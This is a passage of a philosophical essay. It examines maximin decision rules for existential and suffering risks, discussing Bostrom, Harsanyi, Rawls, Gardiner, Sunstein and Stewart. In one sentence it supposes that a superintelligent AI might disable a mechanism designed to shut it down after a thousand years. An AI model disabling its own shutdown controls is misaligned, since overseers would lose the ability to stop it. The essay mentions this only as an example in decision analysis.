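So far we have assumed that C is certain to make the future of suffering less severe. Suppose instead that no action can reduce the suffering, so that C also yields −1000 in S3. All three actions then have the same lowest payoff in the table, but the table's figures are rounded. Consuming now gives people one more unit of enjoyment before the suffering begins, so a more exact payoff for A in S3 is −999, and maximin selects A. Bostrom's argument works just as well with unavoidable suffering as with unavoidable extinction, because in both cases the only benefits that count are those people receive before or during the worst outcome.

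The same thing happens if C might fail. In one state, people spend their spare resources on softening the future, the measures don't work, and the payoff is −1000. Maximin again selects A, by one unit. This is the earlier problem of the rocket that might miss its asteroid. A measure against suffering can change maximin's choice only if it works in every state in which the suffering might otherwise be at its worst.

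Few measures are certain to improve the worst case, as maximin requires. To illustrate the difference between extinction risks and s-risks, Daniel imagined a way to ensure that a superintelligent AI shuts down by default after a thousand years. The shutdown would do little to prevent extinction, but it would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that, which would limit how bad the worst case could be. However, the mechanism might break or the AI might disable it, and under maximin any chance of that leaves the measure with no value, because the worst case stays the same.

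A defender of the suffering reply could look for measures that do some good in every state. If C improved even the worst possible future by two units, it would beat the party by one. This might be true of some broad measures, such as teaching people to care about all beings that can suffer, but it's hard to see how anyone could guarantee it. The defender could also leave complete failure off the list as too unlikely, but the rule would then need a plausibility threshold.

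### Would maximin choose extinction?

If a future of suffering is worse than extinction, one way to rule it out is to make sure that humanity has no future. Call this action D, and assume for now that it's painless, immediate and certain to work. Its payoff is zero in every state. The lowest payoff is −400 for C and −1000 for A and B, so maximin selects D.

Maximin would recommend D even if the secure future (S4) had a probability of 999,999 in a million. D gives up a payoff of 1000 in that state to avoid a loss in a state that will almost certainly not occur. Critics can use this as a second *reductio ad absurdum*, and it is harder to dismiss than the party example, which at least leaves humanity with a chance. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew reaches a related conclusion from a milder form of risk aversion.

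Bostrom's own example of a beneficial existential catastrophe is much narrower, because it prevents a worse one that would "otherwise certainly have occurred". Maximin requires only that the worse catastrophe be possible. In another note, he writes that humanity should ideally acquire the means to end its own existence, in case long and careful collective deliberation led it to prefer a quick end, which he considers fairly unlikely. He warns that this ability might be beneficial only if people first became wise enough not to use it by mistake. A follower of maximin with D available would have no reason to deliberate first, since waiting would leave the future of suffering possible.

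The same reasoning has appeared on a smaller scale in medical ethics. In *A rational cure for prereproductive stress syndrome* (2004), Matti Häyry argued that having children is irrational. A couple who have no child neither harm nor benefit anyone, which he counted as a value of zero, but if they have one, the child's life might be terrible. In practice, he suggested only that people who seek advice before conceiving could be told that it's all right not to have children. Critics replied that accepting a small chance of the worst outcome is not irrational, and that his argument works only if maximin is the sole test of a rational choice. If every couple followed this reasoning, humanity would go extinct within a lifetime.

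Maximin selects D only if D can't fail. Suppose an attempt to end humanity might leave survivors who go on to a future of suffering. D then has a possible payoff of −1000 or less, so it ranks below C if C is reliable and below A if C is not. Even if the attempt succeeded completely, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which Bostrom thinks conceivable, though far from certain, and that species could have a terrible future of its own. No real action can rule out all of these outcomes, so in practice maximin doesn't favour ending humanity.

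The following table gives the action that maximin selects in each case, counting the extra unit of enjoyment from consumption.

| | D is unavailable or might fail | D is certain to work |
|---|---|---|
| C is certain to soften the suffering | C | D |
| C might fail | A | D |

The suffering reply works only in the top left cell, where people have a sure way to soften the worst future but no sure way to prevent it by ending humanity. A defender who counts every possible failure ends up with the party, while one who ignores unlikely failures has to explain why unlikely failures to end humanity should still count.

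Maximin also rejects D only because D might fail, which is little comfort. Most people would say ending humanity is wrong because it would kill everyone alive without their consent and destroy a future that might be very good. Neither reason affects what maximin recommends here, except through the deaths' effect on D's payoff.

People who think that preventing suffering matters most can reject D without relying on its chance of failure. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Simon Knutsson (2025) argues that involuntary extinction through mass death should be treated roughly like any other involuntary mass death, with each death counting as a disaster for the person who dies. He distinguishes this from an extinction that everyone accepts and that involves no suffering. He advises looking for measures that reduce both extinction risk and the risk of vast suffering, such as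 preventing major wars. There is also a strategic reason to reject D, because an attempt to cause extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and make cooperation with people who hold other values impossible.

### If suffering has no limit

Knutsson explains s-risks by asking readers to imagine a world as terrible as possible, with relentless torment on an astronomical scale. It's doubtful that a most terrible world exists, because one can apparently describe a worse version of any bad future by adding another victim or another year. If so, the actions have no worst outcomes to compare using maximin.

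Suppose we replace S3 with an endless series of states numbered n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In state n, A and B yield −1000n and C yields −400n. C is better than A and B in every one of these states, and its advantage grows without limit. But none of the three actions has a lowest payoff. We could say that the lower limit of each is minus infinity, but then all three are tied. Leximin can't break this tie, because it begins by comparing worst outcomes and there are none. The agent can't appeal to dominance either, because C does worse than A in S1 and S2.

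An endless list of states is a problem for maximin only if an action's payoffs fall without limit. If the payoffs got closer and closer to −1000 without ever reaching it, the agent could treat −1000 as the action's lowest payoff and compare it with the lowest payoffs of other actions.

Expected utility can handle such a series if the worse futures become unlikely fast enough. Suppose state n has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, given that some future of suffering occurs. The average payoff in those futures is then −2000 for A and B and −800 for C, so an agent can compare them. If the probabilities shrink too slowly, the average is infinite and expected utility fails too. Bostrom lists infinite values and extremely small chances among the unresolved problems for theories that add up the value of lives. Maximin has the larger problem because it ignores probabilities even when they would make the options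 comparable.

A single infinitely bad outcome causes similar trouble. *Great Expectations. Part II*, a paper on the mathematics of decision rules, presents standard maximin as a rule for problems in which every payoff is a real number, and minus infinity is not a real number. One could extend the rule by ranking an infinite hell below everything else, but it would then rank all actions that leave such a hell possible as equally bad.

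A certain and painless end to humanity would avoid both problems, because its payoff is zero in every state. Unbounded suffering therefore strengthens the second reductio, since maximin doesn't distinguish between A, B and C but ranks D above all of them.

The Forum discussion touched on this problem through Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to cause infinite suffering unless you hand over your wallet. The user antimonyanthony argued that planning for the worst case seems to favour paying, and that rounding tiny probabilities down to zero or declaring enormous harms practically impossible would go against this approach. Maximin does favour paying if the stranger's threat is the only terrible possibility and paying is sure to remove it. But the stranger might take the wallet and carry out the threat anyway, or a second stranger might punish people who pay.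 If these possibilities are included, paying no longer improves the worst case, and maximin favours keeping the wallet only if the money is of some use in the worst of them.

Physics might limit the total amount of suffering. Bostrom cites a calculation that a civilisation which saved all the mass and energy within its reach until the universe had cooled could perform up to 10¹²¹ irreversible computations. If suffering requires computation, and each computation can produce only a limited amount of it, total suffering is limited too. But a follower of maximin has to allow for the possibility that the physics is wrong. Knutsson adds that future beings might have a greater capacity for suffering than any that exist now. A theory of value could set its own floor, below which further suffering makes an outcome no worse, but many people would find it hard to accept that a billion more victims would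 make no difference.

### How the reply depends on the theory of value

The suffering reply doesn't require an unusual theory of value. On a symmetric view, suffering counts against a future as much as an equal amount of happiness counts in its favour, so a future with more suffering than happiness is still worse than extinction. Because maximin uses only the order of the outcomes, one such future is enough to make Bostrom's premise false, however much good the other futures contain.

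Suffering-focused views, which give special priority to preventing suffering, rank more futures below extinction. The universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness, if the two are equally intense, has a value of 3 − 1 = 2 units on a symmetric view, so it's better than extinction. If suffering counts more than three times as much as happiness, the universe's value is negative. Someone with that view might give even the secure future in the table a negative payoff, depending on how much suffering it contained.

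Some suffering-focused philosophers doubt that anything has positive value. Knutsson is one of them, although his analysis of risk doesn't depend on it. He sees nothing bad about a planet that stays lifeless. If nothing has positive value, no payoff can be above zero, and a painless end to everything is at least as good as any other action in every state. An agent who maximised expected utility would then choose it too, so the verdict would be a problem for the theory of value, not for maximin. The second reductio is strongest on a symmetric view, where the good future has positive value that maximin ignores.

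This view would also change what maximin favours when a future of suffering is unavoidable. Enjoyment would have value only as far as it made people less miserable, so the most useful way to spend the remaining time would be to relieve illness, grief and hunger.

Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it's bad for somebody. On these views, extinction harms the people who die but not the happy people who would otherwise have been born. Many people who hold them also think it's more important to avoid creating miserable lives than to create happy ones. For them, a future of suffering is still terrible, but the secure future is worth much less than 1000, because most of its value comes from happy lives whose absence would harm nobody. This doesn't change maximin's choice in the table, which didn't depend on the 1000.

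The result is different for someone who cares only about people alive today. If all the victims in S3 are born later, S3 contains nothing that counts as bad, the worst case is again an early extinction, and Bostrom's argument for the party holds. But Bostrom points out that advanced technology might give people unlimited life spans, so the very distant future could matter a great deal even on a person-affecting view. He is thinking of the good these people might enjoy, but they could also live long enough to suffer. As long as that is possible for even one person now alive, a follower of maximin who cares only about the present generation has to plan for it.

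## Why do many theorists reject maximin, and when do others defend it?

Bostrom's objection to maximin is part of a longer dispute, most of which doesn't concern extinction. Many decision theorists reject the rule because it lets a remote chance of disaster settle any choice, however much there is to gain. Most of its defenders accept this and apply the rule only when nobody knows the probabilities, choosing the safest option means giving up little, and the alternatives could end terribly. Choices about human survival seldom meet these conditions, because no action makes survival certain and people who value a long future have a great deal to gain.

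### The job in Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi says that most theorists favoured maximin or some modification of it from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. He says they turned to expected utility after they began to notice how often maximin recommended things that no sensible person would do. His main example against the rule, in what is a review of Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, is an ordinary choice between two jobs.

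Someone who lives in New York has two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is interesting and well paid, but it is in Chicago and starts the next day, so taking it means catching a plane that might crash. Dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, so maximin selects the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much the person would prefer the job in Chicago.

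Harsanyi gives no payoffs, but suppose death is worth 0, the New York job 90 and the Chicago job 100. Expected utility then favours Chicago unless the chance of a crash is above 10 per cent, and real flights are far safer than that. Harsanyi adds that someone who followed maximin could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married, and "would soon end up in a mental institution".

He argues that maximin violates continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, the Chicago offer gets closer to being an excellent job with no risk, so at some point it ought to become the better choice. Under maximin, New York is still better when the chance is one in a billion, and Chicago becomes better only when the chance is exactly zero.

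Harsanyi's example depends on the stipulation that the person who stays in New York has no chance of dying in the near future. In real life a taxi might hit them on the way to work. If we include that possibility, death is the worst outcome of both jobs and maximin no longer favours New York. The choice then depends on some detail of the fatal outcomes, such as which job pays for a nicer last week, and that is presumably the one in Chicago. So maximin makes people absurdly timid when one action is perfectly safe, as in Harsanyi's example, and can make them reckless when none is, as in Bostrom's, where it implies that humanity should party.

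### Does a follower of maximin expect the worst?

Harsanyi argued that maximin relies on implicit probabilities, even though its attraction is that it seems to require none. Suppose someone offers you a choice between two free bets, one paying $100 if a certain candidate wins the next election and the other paying $100 if he loses. It would be silly to refuse both. If you take the bet on his winning, Harsanyi infers that you give him at least an even chance, even if you never thought about probabilities. In the same way, he argued, people who follow maximin act as if the worst possibility had a probability of one, or nearly one, and they are still responsible for a foolish estimate if they leave it unstated.

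This describes Bostrom's example well, because every action there does worst in the same state, but in general different actions may have different worst states. In Sniedovich's table of three alternatives and five scenarios, maximin selects x1, whose payoff is lowest in s2 and s3. But someone certain of s2 would choose x2, as would someone certain of s3. x1 has a higher payoff than the others only in s5, which is x1's own best scenario.

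A follower of maximin therefore doesn't need to expect the worst. They are closer to someone playing against the hostile opponent described earlier. Harsanyi could reply that this is no improvement, because natural events aren't a response to our choices. I think he'd be right about planes and asteroids. The charge that maximin amounts to one absurd probability estimate is a little unfair, but the Chicago example doesn't depend on that charge.

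### Rawls's conditions

Rawls never proposed maximin as a general rule. In *A Theory of Justice* he called it unusual, a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and he listed three features that make a situation suitable for it:

1. The agent has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. The agent cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other actions have outcomes that one can hardly accept.

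Rawls thought these three features supported maximin best in combination, and most clearly when all three held to the highest degree. Harsanyi's traveller faces only one of them, the unacceptable outcome. Safety records give a good idea of how often planes crash, and the traveller badly wants the Chicago job. Rawls could therefore have taken the flight without contradicting his defence of maximin.

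A little algebra shows why the conditions work together. Suppose a safe action yields m for certain. A risky one yields m + g if things go well and m − L if they go badly, which happens with probability p. The risky action has the higher expected utility only if

p < g / (g + L).

The gain from a successful gamble, g, is small when the agent cares little for further gains, and the loss from a failed one, L, is large when the bad outcome is unacceptable. If L is 999 times g, the gamble is worth taking only if the probability of failure, p, is below 1 in 1,000. An agent who can't estimate p, and has no reason to think it that small, would do well to choose the safe option.

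Harsanyi thought maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but only when its choice has the highest expected utility available or almost the highest. Where maximin and expected utility maximization lead to very different choices, he found the second rule's choice reasonable every time. This is a good argument against treating maximin as a basic principle of rationality, but a weaker one against using it as a rule of thumb. Someone who can't estimate the probabilities still has to decide, and Rawls's conditions pick out cases where the answer is fairly clear without those estimates.

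In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty and his principle for distributing goods were "two very different things", and he defended the principle without using the rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he also came to hold that the rule could not justify the principle by itself. The people who took up his three conditions were mostly interested in the environment.

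### Gardiner's precautionary principle

The precautionary principle says, roughly, that it is better to take precautions now than to deal with serious harm later. Governments and campaigners have written many versions of it. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement, written at a 1998 conference of environmental advocates, goes further and calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established how it would cause harm.

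Derek Turner and Lauren Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, found both the Rio and Wingspread versions of the principle too vague to guide anyone. A government that takes no precautions complies with the Rio wording, so long as it doesn't give scientific uncertainty as its excuse. The Wingspread wording doesn't specify who should pay, how much precaution is enough or what counts as a threat. Turner and Hartzell suspected that any version precise enough to be useful would also be open to decisive objections.

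In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner tried to give a precise and defensible version of the principle. Under his Rawlsian version, people should avoid the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. To show its appeal, he imagined a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot.

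Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops met them too. His further requirement that the outcomes considered be "realistic" matters a great deal for extinction, because it means that only credible threats count.

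Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, call Gardiner's paper seminal and observe that more and more writers advocate a precautionary principle specifically for catastrophes. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), however, argues that a handful of practices from navigation capture our intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's principle does. Some critics accept that his principle is coherent but point out that it covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want. Katie Steele, in *The precautionary principle* (2006), doubts that precaution requires a new decision rule and thinks it is better understood as advice on setting up a decision, such as including every potential outcome even when its probability is uncertain.

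Everyday practice gives another reason to doubt that maximin captures what people mean by precaution. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from a risky activity, making the harm less likely, reducing the amount of harm, and repairing the damage. Most everyday precautions, such as inspecting aircraft or vaccinating children, make a harm less likely without ruling it out. Maximin ignores that reduction in likelihood, as it does when the harm is extinction.

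### Sunstein on regulation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, considered whether regulators should try to eliminate the worst of the worst cases. His general answer was no, because doing so is likely to reduce well-being. (The abstract in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* calls the rule "not a good idea", while the one on Harvard Law School's website calls it "a terrible idea".) He allowed four exceptions:

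- The worst case is very bad and not improbable.
- The worst case is highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating it may be worthwhile in terms of expected value.
- Regulators face Knightian uncertainty.
- The probability distribution has a "fat tail", meaning that very bad outcomes are more probable than usual.

The exceptions for very bad worst cases, whether probable or improbable, don't require maximin, because a regulator who weighed costs and benefits in the ordinary way would also eliminate those dangers. Bostrom's case for reducing existential risk is of this kind, since he holds that the stakes make even a tiny reduction worthwhile. An expected utility calculation can also account for a fat tail if the tail's shape is known. Of the exceptions, only Knightian uncertainty might give maximin an independent role.

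Even there, Sunstein saw a problem with maximin when eliminating a danger is very costly or means giving up very large gains. He warned regulators about losing "miracles", technologies with a small or unknown chance of an extraordinarily high payoff. A follower of maximin ignores these payoffs because the rule compares options only by their worst outcomes.

By 2024, Sunstein was somewhat more sympathetic to maximin than he had been. He rejected the charge that only an infinitely risk-averse person would use it. That charge makes sense if people know the probabilities and disregard them, but under pure Knightian uncertainty they have no probabilities to disregard. He also rejected the argument, which Harsanyi's election bet illustrates, that everyone has probabilities because everyone makes choices. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about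 cars and strangers, but it doesn't follow that the dogs know what the chances are. We could likewise get a political scientist to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, an example Sunstein takes from the philosopher Jon Elster, but nobody would act on the estimate.

He added a rough test for using maximin without probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields between −5 and 10 and another between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the first because its worst outcome is better. That seems right if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. But if that difference is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is large, the second option looks better. Unlike maximin itself, the test requires payoffs that measure how much better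 one outcome is than another.

He also described a society that faces dozens of possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers that are very likely. If it spent heavily on eliminating even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left for the likely dangers. Following maximin strictly would be even odder, because removing one catastrophe out of twenty wouldn't improve the worst case if the other nineteen were just as bad.

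Artificial intelligence is one of Sunstein's examples. Some people think it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, and he saw no basis for deciding whether the chance of horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent. Eliminating the worst outcomes would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He did not think any simple rule could settle such cases. Where the chance of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent, he considered strong protective measures reasonable, even if some turned out to be unnecessary.

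### Do choices about extinction meet Rawls's conditions?

Whether anyone has reliable probabilities depends on the danger. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike the Earth, but a new technology has no track record. Sunstein gives the example of whether at least a hundred million people will be alive in 10,000 years. He thinks most people can say little more than that the probability is above zero and below one. Still, people who estimate existential risks usually consider some threats likelier than others. Rawls's condition about probabilities therefore holds for only some existential risks, and only partly.

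The condition about further gains is much harder to meet. Imagine that humanity can settle for a modest, secure future worth 100 or try for a vast one worth 100,000, at some risk of extinction, which is worth 0. Maximin selects the modest future. Expected utility favours the gamble unless the probability of extinction is above 99.9 per cent. Someone who values the vast future a thousand times as highly cares about gains above the guaranteed minimum, so they cannot use Rawls's defence of maximin. This applies to Bostrom, because most of the lives in his larger estimates depend on space colonisation, and a secure future that wasted nearly all of humanity's potential might count as an existential catastrophe by his definition.

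However, accepting a 99 per cent chance of extinction for the sake of a bigger civilisation sounds mad, and many people would sooner doubt the payoffs than take the gamble. They might think that a good and lasting future on Earth is already nearly as valuable as anything humanity could achieve. On that view, the gamble risks an enormous loss for a small gain, so maximin's choice is sensible. The disagreement is mostly about how much the size of a civilisation adds to its value, which no decision rule can settle.

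Rawls's condition, that people need only a certain amount of goods to carry out their plan of life, was controversial even for individuals. Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* asks whether this describes rational people in general or only "somewhat eccentric persons". The condition is even harder to apply to humanity as a whole, which has no agreed plan and so no agreed point at which it would have enough.

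Extinction is about as clear an example as possible of an outcome that one can hardly accept. But Rawls was describing the outcomes of the rejected actions, and he assumed that the selected action would avoid anything comparable. In Bostrom's example, consuming now also ends in extinction. The minimum it guarantees is a party, and almost everyone cares a good deal about what they could gain beyond that.

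Defenders of maximin who accept Rawls's conditions therefore don't have to endorse partying. Bostrom's argument works against maximin as an unrestricted rule for existential risk, but the restricted rule doesn't apply to his example. However, the restricted rule offers no guidance whenever no action can secure a tolerable minimum, which is the usual situation with human survival.

Maximin looks more promising in one kind of case. Suppose a new technology would make life slightly better but might, for all anyone knows, kill everyone some years later. The payoffs are again illustrative.

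| Action | Technology is harmless | Technology is deadly | Unpreventable doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 1001 | 2 | 2 |
| Do without it | 1000 | 1000 | 1 |

If the technology is the only danger, all three conditions hold. Doing without it guarantees 1000, using it could gain at most one more unit, and using it could end in extinction. Maximin selects doing without it, as most people would. But if we include the column for unpreventable doom, the lowest payoff is 2 for using the technology and 1 for doing without it, so maximin selects using it. Gardiner's principle can give the sensible answer here only if something excludes unpreventable doom from the list of outcomes.

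### Does a plausibility threshold answer Bostrom?

Nearly everyone who defends the precautionary principle adds a plausibility threshold. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, reports agreement among scholars that a threat must be a realistic possibility before it justifies precautions. Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement". Others call it a *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles.

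A threshold would almost certainly exclude Bostrom's example, because spontaneous vacuum decay is so rare. If vacuum decay were the only existential catastrophe we couldn't prevent, the threshold would restore the sensible answer about the technology. It would also change maximin's choice in the example from earlier sections from consuming now to reducing extinction risk.

The threshold deals with Bostrom's example, but his argument also works with any safeguard that costs something and might fail, and such failures are realistic. To block the argument completely, the threshold would have to exclude every such failure.

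Ignoring states below a probability threshold lets maximin give some credit for making extinction less likely. Suppose an agent ignores any state with a probability below 1 in 1,000. If a programme cut the chance of extinction from 0.11 per cent to 0.09 per cent, maximin would treat the danger as gone. It would give no credit to a programme that cut the chance from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. This is a new oddity, since the second programme reduces the risk by 950 times as much.

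The result also depends on how finely the agent divides the states. Ten causes of extinction, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000, fall below the threshold. If they can't occur together, their combined probability is 1 in 200, which is above it. An agent could avoid this by adding up all the causes of extinction before applying the threshold, but then vacuum decay, which the threshold had excluded, would count again as part of a much larger total.

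### Objections to the threshold

One objection is that the threshold brings probability back into a rule that appealed to people because it didn't need it. Hopster asks how people who use precaution only when they can't calculate probabilities can justify calling a possibility realistic. A defender can reply that sorting threats into credible and incredible requires much less knowledge than assigning each one a probability. Hopster's example is the fear that 5G networks will damage people's health. Regulators can dismiss it without calculating its probability because it has no credible scientific basis.

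That reply works for easy cases. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson raised a harder one, which Hopster illustrates with a climate model that gives an 18 per cent chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet will start to collapse by 2050. The model may be inadequate, so the agent has to combine the figure with a judgment about how far to trust the model, and it isn't clear how. The same problem arises for dangers whose calculated probability is far below the threshold, because, as Bostrom points out, an analysis may contain hidden mistakes. Hopster believes a defender of precaution can solve this problem, and he recommends ordinary cost–benefit analysis where both the probabilities and the outcomes are clear.

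Critics also object that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Turner and Hartzell ask how much evidence people need to call something a threat. If the standard is too low, every activity counts as a threat. If it's too high, the principle no longer applies under scientific uncertainty, the situation it was meant for.

Hopster replies that a vague boundary can still have clear cases on either side, as most useful boundaries do. He also defends a sliding standard, under which precautions against a greater catastrophe require less evidence. The evidence must first meet a minimum standard, so that nobody can justify precautions against a fantasy by making it more horrible. Hopster's reply seems right for a principle that adjusts the size of the precaution to the strength of the evidence, since a small misjudgment about the evidence then makes a small difference. Under maximin, however, a state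 that counts for nothing just below the boundary can determine the whole decision if it falls just above, so an agent who uses maximin needs a more exact boundary than Hopster's reply provides.

Neil Manson objected in 2002 that precautions can carry catastrophic risks of their own. According to Turner and Hartzell, he was criticizing a version of the precautionary principle under which the mere possibility of catastrophe requires a remedy. He compared it to Pascal's wager. Pascal recommended belief in God as a precaution against eternal suffering, but for all anyone knows, there is a God who rewards people for following the evidence and punishes those who believe out of caution. Similarly, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe in the long run, so the principle requires people both to take it and to avoid it.

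The usual reply is that a mere possibility of catastrophe is not enough. If there is good evidence that an activity could be catastrophic and none that the precaution could be, the symmetry between them disappears. Hopster also draws on Daniel Steel, who requires precautions to be proportionate, meaning that they do no more harm than the threat they address and keep side effects as small as possible.

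These replies deal with far-fetched side effects but not with realistic ones. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent a climate catastrophe, but critics fear that it could cause another. If both dangers are credible and both could end in extinction, the threshold excludes neither, and proportionality requires comparing their probabilities. Maximin ignores probabilities, so under it we would have to choose between two possible extinctions by the small comforts that precede them, as in Bostrom's party example.

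### Stewart on precaution and trade-offs

Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle, when stated precisely, is incoherent because it conflicts with other principles that nearly everyone accepts. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proofs assume people can compare the likelihoods of events and the values of outcomes, whereas the principle's most important uses are in cases where they can't. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Rush Stewart (2025) shows that the conflict remains without those assumptions.

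Stewart allows some events to have no ranking by likelihood. He also doesn't require a complete ranking of actions, and assumes only that, given any list of actions, the agent can mark at least one as acceptable. Two acceptable actions may be equally good or impossible to compare, as in a choice between patriotism and pacifism.

His first theorem concerns a precautionary principle under which an agent must reject whichever of two actions is more likely to end in catastrophe, and may choose either if the chances are equal. For example, actions X and Y might each have a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. X has a 9 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a far worse future of suffering, while Y has those chances reversed and is otherwise the same. The precautionary principle permits both actions. But most people also accept that making a worse outcome less likely improves an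 action, other things being equal. By that principle only X should be acceptable, so the agent can't hold both principles.

The precautionary principle in this theorem is closer to maxipok than to maximin, since it depends only on the probability of catastrophe and not on its severity. Maximin does no better, because it ranks X and Y equally when both could end in the future of suffering, even if one is much likelier to end in catastrophe overall. The proof requires that one catastrophe be likelier than another under the same action. An agent who couldn't make that comparison would escape the contradiction, but would have little use for a principle about which action is likelier to go wrong.

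The second theorem uses a weaker principle, under which an agent must reject an action only if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to end in catastrophe, neither chance is negligible, and neither catastrophe is preferable to the other. The second condition amounts to a plausibility threshold. Stewart shows that this principle conflicts with even a minimal willingness to make trade-offs, as in the following hypothetical pair of policies.

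| | Extinction | Mediocre future | Excellent future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Bold policy | 2% | 1% | 97% |

If 2 per cent counts as sufficiently more likely than 1 per cent, the principle forbids the bold policy. Anyone who finds the bold policy acceptable, or would accept any other pair with the same structure, has to reject the principle.

Stated this way, the contradiction follows almost immediately, and a determined defender of precaution could insist that no future is good enough to justify the extra risk. The theorem is valuable because it rules out some easier replies. Steel had objected that any choice of which gain exactly offsets a given increase in the chance of catastrophe would be arbitrary. Stewart answers that nothing has to offset it exactly, because the bold policy only needs to be acceptable. Boyer-Kassem had objected that fatal and non-fatal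 outcomes may be impossible to compare, but an action can be acceptable even if they are.

Stewart suggests that the trouble may come from weighing trade-offs and taking precautions at the same time, and he explores doing them in turn instead of abandoning precaution. The agent first discards every action that fails to maximise expected utility under at least one permissible probability distribution, then applies maxmin expected utility to the actions that remain. Paul Bartha and his co-authors prefer the opposite order, in which the agent avoids catastrophe first and then maximises expected utility. In the example without a future of suffering, consuming now would pass Stewart's first step only if some permissible distribution gave the preventable threat a probability of no more than 1 in 999.

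## Does maximin do better with ranges of probability?

Maxmin expected utility, the last step in Stewart's proposal, is a form of worst-case reasoning that takes probabilities into account. An agent who can't settle on one probability for each state uses a range, and judges each action by its lowest expected utility in that range. In the earlier example, this rule recommends partying only if the agent's range includes a probability of about 99 per cent for unpreventable doom. It does less well with safeguards that might achieve nothing, and it can lead an agent to avoid free information.

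### Ellsberg's two urns

The working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal article 1989), begins with a thought experiment of Daniel Ellsberg's. Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is either red or black. Urn A holds 50 of each colour, but nobody knows the mix in urn B. A person can win $100 by correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A.

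No probabilities fit these choices. Someone who prefers betting on black from urn A to black from urn B should think that urn B has less than an even chance of yielding black. By the same reasoning, they should think it has less than an even chance of yielding red, but the two chances have to add up to one.

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg argued that many reasonable people don't want to follow the standard axioms of expected utility in such situations, but that their behaviour is still "deliberate and orderly". This is a problem for Harsanyi, who thought he could infer a person's probabilities from their bets.

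In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, the person knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability and so considers several. Suppose they think that anything from 40 to 60 of its balls could be black. Then a bet on either color from urn B is worth at least $40 on average, while either bet on urn A is worth $50. (This counts payoffs in dollars, for simplicity.) A cautious person who compares the lowest figures will choose urn A. The lowest figure for black assumes 40 black balls and the lowest figure for red assumes 60, so the person isn't relying on a single pessimistic opinion about urn B.

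### From urns to a rule

Write C for the set of probability distributions that the agent admits. The agent takes the action that solves

maxₐ minₚ Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

where p can be any distribution in C. The sum is the expected utility of action a under one distribution. The agent works it out for every distribution in C, keeps the lowest result for each action, and takes the action whose lowest result is highest.

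If C contains a single distribution, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If C contains every possible distribution, the rule is ordinary maximin, because an act's lowest possible expected payoff is its payoff in the worst state, reached when the distribution gives that state a probability of one. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, describes both extremes and adapts the story of the hostile opponent to the cases in between. The opponent now picks a distribution from C rather than a state, so the agent's evidence limits how much harm the opponent can do.

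Gilboa and Schmeidler also showed which preferences lead to the rule. The standard theory includes an independence axiom, under which someone who prefers one bet to another must still prefer it after mixing both with the same third bet. This rules out a natural preference for hedging. If you toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on red or black from urn B, your chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains, so a cautious person might prefer the coin toss to either bet alone.

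Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore require independence only when the third bet has the same value in every state, and so can't serve as a hedge. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good bets never makes the agent worse off. These axioms, together with more familiar conditions such as transitivity, hold exactly when the agent ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

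### How likely would doom have to be?

Bostrom's argument depended on unpreventable doom (S1), which made consuming now (A) one unit better than reducing extinction risk (B). Leave out the future of suffering again, and let q be the probability of S1. Suppose that the rest of the probability is split so that the preventable threat (S2) gets 10 per cent of it and the secure future (S4) gets 90 per cent. The expected utilities are then

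EU(A) = 2q + 900.2(1 − q)

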